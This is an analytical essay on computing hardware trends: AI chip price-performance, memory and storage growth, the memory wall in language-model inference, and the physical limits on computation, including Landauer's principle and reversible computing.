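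The growth was uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. It then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which went from about a fifth of spending at the end of 2024 to about four-fifths a year later. Blackwell chips use a version of the same manufacturing process as the H100 and H200, so smaller transistors can explain very little of this jump.

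A growth rate based on less than three years of data, with one large step in the middle, is fairly unreliable. The first and last quarters alone imply about 40% a year. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, which is 32% a year. The recent rate may reflect a real acceleration, or just a short window that includes a new generation of chips.

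Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers being processed, so that shorter numbers don't inflate the result. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gets the same score as one that performs 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The 49% therefore leaves out most of the gain from shorter formats. This is a reasonable way to compare hardware, but it understates the benefit to a developer whose model works equally well with 8 bits.

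Prices also affect measured performance per dollar. The figure for the H100 and H200 rose by 25% between early 2023 and late 2025, although Epoch AI used the same technical specifications throughout, because the estimated price fell from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation reduced its real value further. Google's TPU v6e scores about two and a half times as high as Nvidia's best Blackwell chip in the data, but Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the Nvidia price includes Nvidia's profit margin. A fall in that margin would raise measured performance per dollar even if the technology did not improve.

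All these figures also use the peak performance on each chip's specification sheet. Real programs often run well below the peak because chips have to wait for data, and this slows some designs more than others.

### A continuing trend or a narrower one?

AI chips have kept improving at the older pace, at least for the work they do well. Koh and Magee's figures imply that calculations per dollar historically grew about 36% a year, if those figures are logarithmic. Epoch AI's long-run rate of 32% is close to that, and its rate since 2023 is higher. If general capability means arithmetic operations per dollar, the overall trend has continued since clock speeds stopped rising.

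But these operations are less versatile than the ones in the earlier record. *AI Chips*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI chips partly as chips that gain speed and efficiency on AI calculations at the expense of other calculations. Transistors could replace vacuum tubes throughout a computer, but an AI chip can't replace an ordinary processor in this way. If 90% of a program suits an AI chip and runs 100 times as fast there, Amdahl's law implies that the whole program runs only 9.2 times as fast. If half of it suits the chip, the whole program runs less than twice as fast.

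Specialization may itself be a result of slower progress in general-purpose processors. A specialized chip that is ten times as fast as an ordinary one keeps its lead for about six years if ordinary processors improve by 48% a year, and for about thirty years if they improve by 8%. Thompson estimates that a buyer would need 167,000 chips for a design with this tenfold advantage to pay for itself at the faster rate of improvement, but only 27,000 at the slower rate. With a twofold advantage, the number falls from a million to 81,000. Designs that were barely worth making in the 1990s therefore became profitable once ordinary processors improved more slowly.

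The meaning of "computation" has changed before. Nordhaus rated pre-war machines mainly by how fast they could add. The practical value of specialized hardware depends on how much of the work people want done can run on it. That share has grown as neural networks have taken over tasks such as translation and programming, so a narrow kind of arithmetic now has many uses. The figures for AI chips are therefore good evidence about the cost of running AI, but rather poor evidence about the cost of running a payroll system or a web browser.

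Even for AI, the growth rate depends on which work is measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's total capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both increases come partly from buying more chips. The 4.6-fold figure is based on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic.

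## Have storage and bandwidth kept pace with computation?

A faster processor finishes a job sooner only if memory and networks can supply data in time. Between 1986 and 2007, storage and bandwidth grew far more slowly than computation. At the annual rates that Hilbert and López found, the world's computing capacity grew about 15,000-fold, two-way telecommunication 180-fold, storage 77-fold and one-way broadcasting only about 3.4-fold. The world could therefore carry out about 190 times as many instructions per second for each byte of storage in 2007 as in 1986.

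*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store and Compute*, Hilbert and López's companion article on method, measures computation in millions of instructions per second, and storage and communication in optimally compressed bits, so that a wasteful file format does not count as extra information. Koh and Magee's per-dollar records, which leave out growth in the number of devices, show a smaller gap between computation and the other two. If their rates are logarithmic, computation per dollar doubled relative to storage per dollar about every 15 years, and relative to information transport about every six years. The storage gap is barely larger than the margins of error.

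The closest thing to a successor seems to be Hilbert's 2016 study of installed bandwidth in 172 countries from 1986 to 2014. It leaves out storage and computation, so later trends have to be inferred from data on individual technologies.

### Main memory

Main memory holds the programs and data that a processor is using. Most of it is DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. According to the textbook figures that Rieber quotes, the capacity of a DRAM chip quadrupled every three years for about two decades, and then its growth slowed twice. The pace has not recovered. The largest standard chips held 4 gigabits around 2010, and Samsung announced a 32-gigabit chip in 2023.

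| Period | Capacity of one DRAM chip | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 years to 1998 | Fourfold every three years | 59% |
| 1998–2006 | Twofold every two years | 41% |
| 2006–2010 | Twofold in four years | 19% |
| 2010–2023 | Eightfold in 13 years | 17% |

Capacity per dollar followed a similar path. Rieber found that it grew almost exactly exponentially for many years and then slowed. SRAM, a faster kind of memory that usually sits on the processor, became much cheaper between 1980 and 1990 but improved more slowly after that.

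DRAM is hard to shrink because a capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Manufacturers have made capacitors taller and narrower to save area, which gets harder with each generation.

Memory makers have had more success with bandwidth. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips that sits beside the processor and exchanges data with it over more than a thousand wires at once. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can read 3.35 terabytes a second from it, while the B200 has 180 gigabytes and reads 8 terabytes a second. The two chips came out about two years apart, so bandwidth per chip grew by roughly 55% a year. But every layer is another DRAM chip to manufacture, so stacking puts more memory near the processor without making each bit cheaper.

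### Disks and flash

In 1991 IBM sold a 3.5-inch hard disk that held one gigabyte, and in 2007 Hitachi sold one that held a terabyte. Between those two disks, capacity grew 54% a year. Much of this growth came from more sensitive read heads, which could detect smaller magnetized spots. In the mid-2000s manufacturers also turned the magnetization of each spot upright, which let them pack the spots more tightly.

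Growth then slowed to 17% a year, from 4 terabytes for the largest drives in 2011 to 30 terabytes for a drive Seagate introduced in 2024. Very small magnetic grains can flip at room temperature and lose their data. More stable materials prevent this, but an ordinary write head cannot magnetize them. Seagate solved this by heating each spot with a laser while writing, a method that reached the market years later than the industry had planned.

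The cost of disk storage fell exponentially for about 30 years, until floods in Thailand destroyed several disk factories in October 2011. Rieber reports that prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat. This hurt companies that had priced their own services on the assumption that disks would keep getting cheaper. Rieber contrasts this interruption with the trend in clock speeds, which physics ended.

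The floods probably do not explain the whole slowdown. Factories can be rebuilt in a year or two, but the capacity of the largest drives grew slowly for more than a decade. Prices also did not drop quickly back to the old trend line, which is consistent with Farmer and Lafond's random-walk model, in which the effects of a shock persist.

Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, stores charge in cells. One way to increase its capacity is to store more bits in each cell by distinguishing finer levels of charge. One bit needs two levels, two bits need four, three need eight and four need sixteen. Each added bit doubles the number of levels, but the gain in capacity shrinks from 100% for the second bit to 50% for the third and 33% for the fourth.

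Shrinking flash cells also stopped working well, because very small cells held too few electrons to store data reliably. Manufacturers got past this by stacking cells vertically inside a single chip. Samsung's first such chip had 24 layers in 2013, and SK hynix began mass-producing one with 321 layers in 2024, an increase of 27% a year. Unlike the layers of an HBM stack, these share many manufacturing steps. A machine can etch one hole through many layers at once, so extra layers cost much less than extra chips. Stacking let flash keep improving without a switch to another technology, and DRAM makers have found nothing as effective at lowering cost per bit. Layer count doesn't measure bits per dollar, however, because taller stacks also take longer to make.

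### Optical fibre and home connections

Long-distance networks send data as light through glass fibres. Early systems used one wavelength per fibre and had to convert the light into electrical signals every few dozen kilometres to strengthen it. Amplifiers that strengthen many wavelengths together made this conversion unnecessary, so in the 1990s operators could multiply a fibre's capacity by sending dozens of wavelengths through it at once.

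Laboratory records for fibres with a single light-carrying core show how quickly that gain slowed. Several groups reached about one terabit per second in 1996. NEC reached 10.9 terabits in 2001 and 101.7 in 2011, and Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology reached 402 in 2024.

| Year | Terabits per second | Growth per year since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | |
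| 2001 | 10.9 | 61% |
| 2011 | 101.7 | 25% |
| 2024 | 402 | 11% |

Between 2001 and 2011, engineers increased capacity mainly by encoding more bits in each wavelength, using the phase and polarization of the light as well as its brightness. That approach is limited by a bound that Claude Shannon derived for noisy channels. The 2024 result came largely from using almost the whole range of wavelengths that standard fibre carries well, so little of that range is left to add. Further growth will depend on adding cores or fibres, which increases capacity but saves money only if the extra cores can share equipment.

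The internet speed available to homes has grown faster. In 1998, the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen proposed that it rises by about 50% a year for the most demanding customers, starting from the 300-bit-per-second modem he used in 1984. AT&T began selling one-gigabit home connections in 2014, which amounts to growth of 65% a year from Nielsen's modem, and five-gigabit connections in 2022. The increase from 2014 to 2022 was only 22% a year, although it reflects one company's choices. Most households buy much slower plans than the fastest available.

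Home internet speeds are limited mainly by the cost of digging up streets and installing equipment in each home, rather than by the capacity of fibre. A single fibre carrying 402 terabits per second could serve 80,000 customers at five gigabits per second each. Slow progress in fibre would therefore affect undersea and other long-distance cables first.

### The memory wall

Inside a computer, the equivalent problem is the memory wall, the growing gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast memory supplies them with data. A simple way to measure it for a given chip is

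$$\text{operations per byte} = \frac{\text{operations per second}}{\text{bytes per second from memory}}.$$

Nvidia's B200 can perform 9,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and read 8 trillion bytes per second, or 1,125 operations for each byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte than this will leave the arithmetic circuits idle part of the time.

Generating text usually requires far fewer operations per byte read from memory than a chip needs to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it reads its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of 4 bits each and uses all of them for every token. The weights take up 50 gigabytes, and the B200 chip takes 6.25 milliseconds to read them. The model does one multiplication and one addition per weight,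 or 200 billion operations in total, which take only 0.022 milliseconds. The chip can therefore produce at most 160 tokens a second for a single user, and its arithmetic circuits are busy about 0.4% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the number of tokens per second, while faster arithmetic would make almost no difference.

Operators reduce this waste by serving many users together. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone's next token. Each user requires two operations per weight, and a weight is half a byte, so each user adds four operations per byte read. Keeping the arithmetic circuits fully busy in this example therefore takes 1,125 / 4, or about 280, users.

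When more requests share a system, each user gets a slower response. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking consortium, published in November 2026. With five simultaneous requests, each user received 161 tokens a second. With 1,536 requests, the system produced 61 times as many tokens a second in total, but each user received only 32. Nine out of ten users received their first token within 0.2 seconds at the lower load and within 9.2 seconds at the higher one.

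Users also cannot share some of the data. While writing, a model stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, for every earlier token in the conversation and rereads them for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes a realistic case in which Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, runs on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output.

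The rack can process all the input tokens in parallel, which requires a lot of arithmetic but little reading. Writing the output requires the opposite. Operators can overlap the two kinds of work by processing one user's input while the rack reads memory for another's output. The total time for a batch of $B$ users is then about

$$\max\left(1.5B,\; 869+0.5B\right)\ \text{milliseconds},$$

where the first term is arithmetic and the second is data movement. With 100 users, arithmetic needs 150 milliseconds and data movement needs 919, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle about five-sixths of the time. Memory is the limit up to 869 users, and arithmetic is the limit beyond that.

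Real systems fall short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of a closely related version of Kimi and estimated that chips achieve about 65% of their stated arithmetic speed but only 30% of their stated memory bandwidth. The bandwidth estimate also reflects the time chips spend exchanging data with one another. With these efficiencies, the formula above gives a crossover of roughly 4,500 users instead of 869, so memory bandwidth limits real systems considerably more than chip specifications suggest.

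Nvidia's H200 provides the most direct evidence for the memory wall. It uses the same processor as the H100 but has more and faster memory. Its bandwidth is 43% higher, and Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports that it runs Llama 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, up to 1.9 times as fast. This speedup is larger than the gain in bandwidth, so capacity probably matters too. Stored as 8-bit numbers, the model's weights take up 70 gigabytes. That leaves 10 gigabytes for users' caches on an H100 and 71 on an H200, so the H200 can serve many more users at once. The 1.9 figure is a best case, though, and other models may gain less.

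### Longer tasks need more memory

AI agents need even more memory because they work on long tasks and keep adding to the context the model must hold in memory. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, the median request has 142,016 tokens of input and only 444 of output. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi imply that the cache for one such request would take up about five gigabytes, and that a hundred of these caches would need as much space as the model itself.

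Whether arithmetic or memory limits such a request depends on how much of the input is new. If all of it is new, the model has to process all of it, and the arithmetic grows faster than the length of the input. Epoch AI finds that at 25,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit at 130 users rather than 869. But an agent's successive requests mostly repeat earlier text. A system that kept the cache can skip processing the repeated text, so it does less arithmetic but has to store and move much more data.

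The caches may not all fit in HBM. SemiAnalysis describes operators moving them to ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives, and sending them between chips when a conversation resumes elsewhere. A delay in any of these transfers can leave an expensive processor idle. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the balance between computation and memory bandwidth varies substantially from one use of agents to another, and argues that data centres will need a wider mix of processors, memory and networks.

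Some designers avoid HBM. Groq's chips keep data in SRAM on the processor and can move 150 terabytes a second, according to *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*. That is nearly 19 times the B200's figure. But SRAM takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM, so a large model has to be spread over many chips, which makes the links between them more important.

### Has memory bandwidth fallen behind in AI?

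The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has recently grown faster than their total arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022, excluding some such as Groq's, had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second by the end of 2025. It estimates that this total was growing 4.1-fold a year, with a range of 4.0 to 4.5. Epoch AI multiplied quarterly shipments by the bandwidth of each kind of chip. The main difficulty was estimating when buyers moved from Nvidia's H100 to its H200, because Nvidia reports sales of the two together.

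Epoch AI estimates that the arithmetic capacity of AI chips grew 3.4-fold a year. Memory bandwidth grew faster, so the number of operations per byte across all AI chips fell by about 17% a year. The memory wall remains a serious constraint, but it has not been getting steadily worse for AI.

In individual products, computation can still grow faster than memory bandwidth. A rack of GB300 chips performs 50% more 4-bit operations than a GB200 rack but has the same memory bandwidth, so the ratio rises from 1,250 to 1,875 operations per byte. The GB300 rack also has about 54% more memory, which helps with long conversations.

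Keeping memory in step with computation has been expensive. Epoch AI finds that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor silicon stayed near 13–14%. By then, buyers were spending almost five times as much on memory as on the silicon that does the arithmetic. If every component's cost is at an unfavourable extreme, memory's share could be anywhere from 42% to 62% for the earlier date and from 54% to 73% for the later one. These ranges overlap, but a rise is still likely because chips also came to carry much more memory. The B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 141 for the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

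### The memory shortage of 2026

The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of HBM by value in 2025, but only 12% of the output of advanced processor silicon, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). HBM prices spiked in early 2026 because demand had outgrown supply, Epoch AI reports. The same manufacturers make the main memory for phones and personal computers, often in the same factories, so producing more HBM can leave less capacity for it.

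The disk shortage of 2011 began with a loss of supply, while this one began with a surge in demand. Both interrupted the growth of performance per dollar, even though the technology did not get worse. The effect on AI chips could be large because memory makes up so much of their cost. At the component cost shares of late 2025, a 50% rise in memory prices would increase a chip's component cost by about 32%. The same rise in the price of processor silicon would add less than 7%.

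High memory prices also encourage manufacturers to build factories, which may eventually bring prices down. But new factories take years to build, and demand may rise before they open. A short price spike is therefore weak evidence about the long-run trend in memory technology, but it can matter a great deal for forecasts of how much AI a company can run next year.

### An index for running AI

Memory often limits how much work a chip can do, so operations per second are a poor measure of it. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore proposes an index for inference (running a trained model) that also counts memory and communication between chips. This Inference Performance Index scores each chip relative to Nvidia's GB300, so a chip with half the GB300's performance scores 0.5.

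Li then combined the scores with chip sales data to get the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents. Capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold, so the figures in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* imply that agent work per unit of arithmetic rose by about 77%.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a chip spends 20% of its time on arithmetic and 80% waiting for data, with no overlap. A new chip does arithmetic 1.5 times as fast and moves data three times as fast. The same job now takes

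$$\frac{0.2}{1.5}+\frac{0.8}{3} = 0.4$$

of the original time, so the new chip is 2.5 times as fast at this job even though its arithmetic improved only 1.5-fold. The H200 is a more extreme case, with a gain of up to 1.9-fold and no improvement in arithmetic at all.

Such gains cannot continue indefinitely unless arithmetic improves too. In the example, even infinitely fast memory would leave 20% of the original time, or 13% with the new chip's faster arithmetic. For a fixed model and request length, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year in the long run, matching arithmetic, the slower-growing of the two inputs. The 4.6-fold growth is faster, but it covers a single year and a different mix of work, and it may partly reflect a one-time improvement as buyers moved to systems better suited to agents.

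A chip's ranking could also depend on the choice of workload, because an index based on short questions would give more weight to some features of a chip than one based on long coding sessions. This makes the index a better guide to the cost of running agents than operations per second, but not a universal measure of computing.

### One general capability or several?

For most purposes, general capability consists of separate capabilities, and a task can't for long grow faster than the scarcest one it needs. Suppose a task starts out using arithmetic and data transport equally and runs them in parallel. If both grow at Koh and Magee's historical rates, after ten years a dollar buys 22 times as much arithmetic but only about seven times as much transport. A buyer who spends the same amount on each as before gets about seven times as much work done, and the arithmetic circuits are idle roughly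 70% of the time.

A sensible buyer would shift spending toward moving data. AI companies have done this with memory, which is why its share of component costs rose. Engineers can also substitute one resource for another. Kimi K2.6 stores its cache in compressed form, which roughly quadruples some of the arithmetic but greatly reduces the data the chip has to read. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this makes the writing stage about three times as fast for a given number of users and raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

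The slowest capability is therefore a weaker limit than a simple bottleneck model implies, as long as such substitutes remain available. But each substitute helps only up to a point. Speculative decoding stops raising throughput once arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and compressing a cache too far discards information the model needs.

Processors, DRAM and flash all benefit from better chipmaking equipment, so their progress can speed up or slow down together. Disks and optical fibre depend more on separate inventions. A forecast based on arithmetic speed alone works reasonably well for training a model on a well-balanced system, but can be badly wrong for an agent that spends most of its time reading memory.

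## How far away are the physical limits?

Some physical limits apply only to a particular technology, while others apply to any possible computer. ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, had about 18,000 vacuum tubes and used 150 kilowatts, or roughly 8 watts per tube. At 8 watts each, the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 chip would need more than 600 gigawatts, more electricity than the United States uses on average. The H100 actually uses 0.7 kilowatts. An engineer in 1946 could have calculated the limits of vacuum tubes correctly and still badly underestimated future computers.

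Silicon may now be in a similar position. Conventional chips can probably become a few hundred times more energy-efficient than they were in 2023, but the limit for any computer that erases information is still millions of times beyond current efficiency.

### What holds silicon back

Leakage, the exception to Dennard's scaling rules, still makes it hard to lower the voltage, because at room temperature some electrons have enough thermal energy to cross a transistor that is switched off. Lowering the gate voltage by 60 millivolts cuts this current tenfold at best, so a swing of 0.3 volts can reduce it 100,000-fold, but a swing of 0.1 volts only about 46-fold. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts. Because the energy per switch depends on the square of the voltage, running them at 0.2 volts would cut it by a factor of 12, but the transistors would be slower and leak for longer during each operation.

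Better transistor shapes have greatly reduced leakage. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that 80 billion transistors of an older, flat design would leak about 520 watts, most of the H100's power budget. In a FinFET, the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon and controls the current better. If each transistor leaked as little as one study measured in FinFETs, the total would be about a hundredth of a watt.

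Wires are a separate problem. The delay along a wire is proportional to its resistance times its capacitance. If engineers shrink a wire's length, width and thickness to 0.7 of their old values, its capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, but its resistance rises 1.4-fold because the cross-section halves. The delay therefore hardly changes, while the transistors at either end get faster. If the thinner wire still has to cross the whole chip, its length stays the same and its delay doubles. Wires also use a lot of energy. In figures that Ho and colleagues collected, sending one bit across a chip takes about four times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation.

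Nearly all of this energy turns into heat, which has to leave through the chip's surface. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre, roughly ten times as much as a kitchen hotplate. Better cooling allows denser chips, but at some density a chip has to run more slowly unless each operation uses less energy.

### How much better conventional chips can get

Ho and colleagues estimated the least energy that a conventional chip could use for one operation on 4-bit numbers. They added the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires:

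$$E = Q_SN_T + C_LLNV^2.$$

Here $Q_S$ is the energy per transistor switch and $N_T$ the number of switches per operation. In the second term, $C_L$ is the capacitance per unit length of wire, $L$ the average length of a wire, $N$ the number of wires charged per operation and $V$ the voltage. The formula omits leakage because it was very small in most cases.

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10<sup>−20</sup> to 10<sup>−18</sup> joules |
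| Switches, and wires charged, per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 picofarads per centimetre |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest estimate of the number of switches is based on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers with about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch each time. The highest estimate allows for control circuits and other overhead. At the middle of every range (on a logarithmic scale), transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> joules, so improving only one of them would save at most half the energy.

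Ho and colleagues then used a computer to draw random values from these ranges many times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of five either way. The H100's efficiency is usually given for 16-bit numbers, so they divided their estimate by 16, assuming that energy rises with the square of the number's length. That put the limit at about 207 times the H100's efficiency, with an even chance that progress stops sooner. In a summary of the paper, they put the remaining room for improvement at 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

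The gap between current chips and the limit depends on the number format, which a single figure doesn't show. Nvidia's B200, at 1,000 watts, performs 9 × 10<sup>12</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, about 520 times below the limit. If 16-bit operations run a quarter as fast, their gap is only about 130-fold. The gaps differ because shorter numbers have saved less energy in real chips than they would under the square rule.

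The estimate is also fairly optimistic about data movement, since it covers mainly the short wires inside an arithmetic unit. Reading a bit from main memory takes about 5 picojoules, according to the same paper. At that rate, a B200 would use 320 watts just to read its memory at full speed. Operators could therefore save much less energy than the improvement in arithmetic implies.

The 200-fold estimate seems to still be in use, unrevised. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, relies on it.

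### Limits on any technology

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information must release heat. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of $k\ln 2$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. After a reset to 0 it has none. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the bit lost. At temperature $T$ this normally means releasing heat of at least

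$$E_{\text{erase}} = kT\ln 2,$$

which at 300 kelvins is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10<sup>−21</sup>, which is $kT$ without the logarithm, but this hardly affects their result because they took the energy per switch from other studies.)

Some philosophers of physics have disputed Landauer's principle. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) defends it as a fairly direct consequence of the second law of thermodynamics. The principle applies to any step in which two different states of the computer lead to the same next state, even if no instruction explicitly erases data. A computer can avoid such steps, so the principle does not set a minimum energy for computation as such.

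The Margolus–Levitin theorem, from quantum mechanics, limits speed. A system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible level needs at least $h/4E$ seconds to reach a fully distinguishable state, where $h$ is Planck's constant. The maximum rate is therefore

$$\frac{4E}{h} \approx 6\times10^{33}\ \text{changes per second for each joule}.$$

The system must contain this energy but need not turn it into heat. At room temperature, a switch with $kT\ln 2$ of energy could change state up to 17 trillion times a second, about 4,000 times the rate of a 4-gigahertz clock.

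The Bekenstein bound limits storage. A sphere of radius $R$ that contains total energy $E$, including the energy equivalent of its mass, can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi RE}{\hbar c\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where $\hbar$ is $h/2\pi$ and $c$ is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, this is about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. A 30-terabyte hard disk holds 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. Even storing one bit on every atom of a kilogram of silicon would give only about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> bits, so the Bekenstein bound is of little use to anyone designing a disk.

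For communication, Claude Shannon showed that a channel with bandwidth $B$ in hertz, signal power $S$ and noise power $N$ can carry at most

$$C = B\log_2\left(1+\frac{S}{N}\right)$$

bits per second with as few errors as the user likes. If the signal is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, each hertz carries about 10 bits per second. Doubling the power raises that to 11, a gain of only 10%. The bound applies to each channel separately, so extra optical fibres still add capacity.

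The speed of light limits how quickly separate parts of a computer can work together. Ho and colleagues point out that light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz. If clock speeds had continued on their old trend, they would have reached 270 gigahertz by 2018, and light would travel about a millimetre per cycle, much less than the width of the chip. Parts of a large computer can still work in parallel on separate pieces of a problem, so this limit mainly affects work that needs frequent communication.

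In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd calculated what one kilogram of matter in a one-litre volume could compute if it used all the energy in its mass. That energy is 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules (from $E = mc^2$), which allows up to 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second under the Margolus–Levitin theorem. He estimated that it could store about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, which is far below the Bekenstein bound.

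Lloyd's limit is about 6 × 10<sup>34</sup> times the speed of a B200. But at this energy density, the kilogram would be a plasma at nearly 600 million kelvins, and no known material could contain it, let alone form circuits. The calculation can rule out faster computers, but it isn't an engineering forecast, because it includes no device, manufacturing method or way to reach even a small fraction of the limit.

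### Turning the gap into years

If efficiency has to improve by a factor of $G$ to reach a limit and doubles every $T_2$ years, the time left is

$$T_2\log_2 G.$$

A million-fold gap is about 20 doublings. At 2.6 years per doubling, the rate for computing since 2000, closing it would take 52 years. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that leading AI chips have doubled their efficiency every two years, which would cut the time to 40 years.

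The same calculation for a real chip requires assuming how many bits an operation erases. Forethought assumes about ten for an operation on 8-bit numbers. Two numbers go in and one comes out, which erases eight bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. The equivalent for 4-bit numbers is about five bits, which would take 1.4 × 10<sup>−20</sup> joules to erase at Landauer's limit. A B200 uses about 1.1 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules per operation, nearly eight million times as much.

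| Starting point and limit | Gap | Doublings | Years at 2.6 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to the central silicon estimate, 16-bit | 207-fold | 7.7 | 20 |
| B200 to Landauer's limit, 30 bits erased per 4-bit operation | 1.3 million-fold | 20.3 | 53 |
| B200 to Landauer's limit, 5 bits erased per 4-bit operation | 7.7 million-fold | 22.9 | 59 |

The assumption about erased bits matters little, because a sixfold difference is only 2.6 doublings. An error in the silicon limit would also have a modest effect. If the limit were a factor of five higher or lower, the silicon trend would last 26 or 14 years from 2023 instead of 20, ending between about 2037 and 2049. The doubling time matters more. If each doubling took five years, silicon would have 38 years left and Landauer's limit would be more than a century away. Progress would also probably slow before reaching the limit, as the remaining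 improvements became harder to find.

### A distant limit can be out of reach

A large gap between current hardware and the physical limits shows only that physics allows improvement. In *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) tested how closely a silicon DRAM cell can approach Landauer's limit. A sensor beside the cell counted individual electrons on the cell's capacitor. The researchers erased the cell 1,998 times at room temperature and used the electrons' movements to calculate the heat released. They gave each erasure effectively unlimited time, because rushing commonly wastes energy.

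The cell still released more heat than Landauer's limit in every case, and the excess grew as erasure became more reliable. To reach the limit, a memory needs two stable states, like two valleys where a ball can rest, but a DRAM cell has only one, and changing the voltage moves it. The stored charge is therefore out of equilibrium from the start, and releasing it wastes energy however slowly the cell operates. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint in many other circuits built from transistors and capacitors.

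Earlier experiments had tested the limit with tiny particles in fluid, trapped ions and magnetic bits. So a different kind of memory might get much closer to the limit than DRAM, but engineers would have to make it cheap, fast and reliable in very large numbers. The 59 years in the table are based on the assumption that engineers find something that works after each of the 23 doublings.

The estimate for silicon has the opposite weakness, because a technology outside its scope could exceed it. Ho and colleagues exclude optical connections, carbon nanotubes, chips that calculate inside their memory, and circuits that recover their energy. If one of these became practical, the general trend could continue even if the silicon estimate were correct.

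### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit does not apply to a computer that never loses information. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so a 0 could have come from any of three input combinations. A reversible computer keeps enough information to undo every step. Bennett explains that any deterministic computation can run this way if it keeps a copy of its input. The machine computes the answer, copies it to blank memory, and then runs backwards to undo its intermediate results rather than erase them. The energy lost per step can then approach zero, but in most designs only as the speed approaches zero too.

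Ordinary chips use roughly a million times Landauer's limit per switch, so avoiding erasure might seem pointless for now. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains why it matters much sooner. An ordinary circuit charges a wire suddenly and loses $\frac{1}{2}CV^2$ as heat, then dumps the stored energy too. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time $T$ and loses only

$$E = \frac{RC}{T}CV^2,$$

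where $R$ is the resistance. If $T$ is 20 times $RC$, the loss is a tenth of the usual amount. The circuit then returns the charge to the power supply, but it can do this only along a path that undoes the step. A gate that erases information has no such path and loses the full switching energy, about a million times $kT\ln 2$.

Real circuits also lose a fixed amount of energy per cycle and leak more energy the longer each cycle takes, so slowing them down eventually wastes energy. They need power supplies that rise and fall in several carefully timed phases, and usually about twice as many transistors. Thornton thinks they are unlikely to suit general-purpose processors and expects them to do better on highly repetitive calculations.

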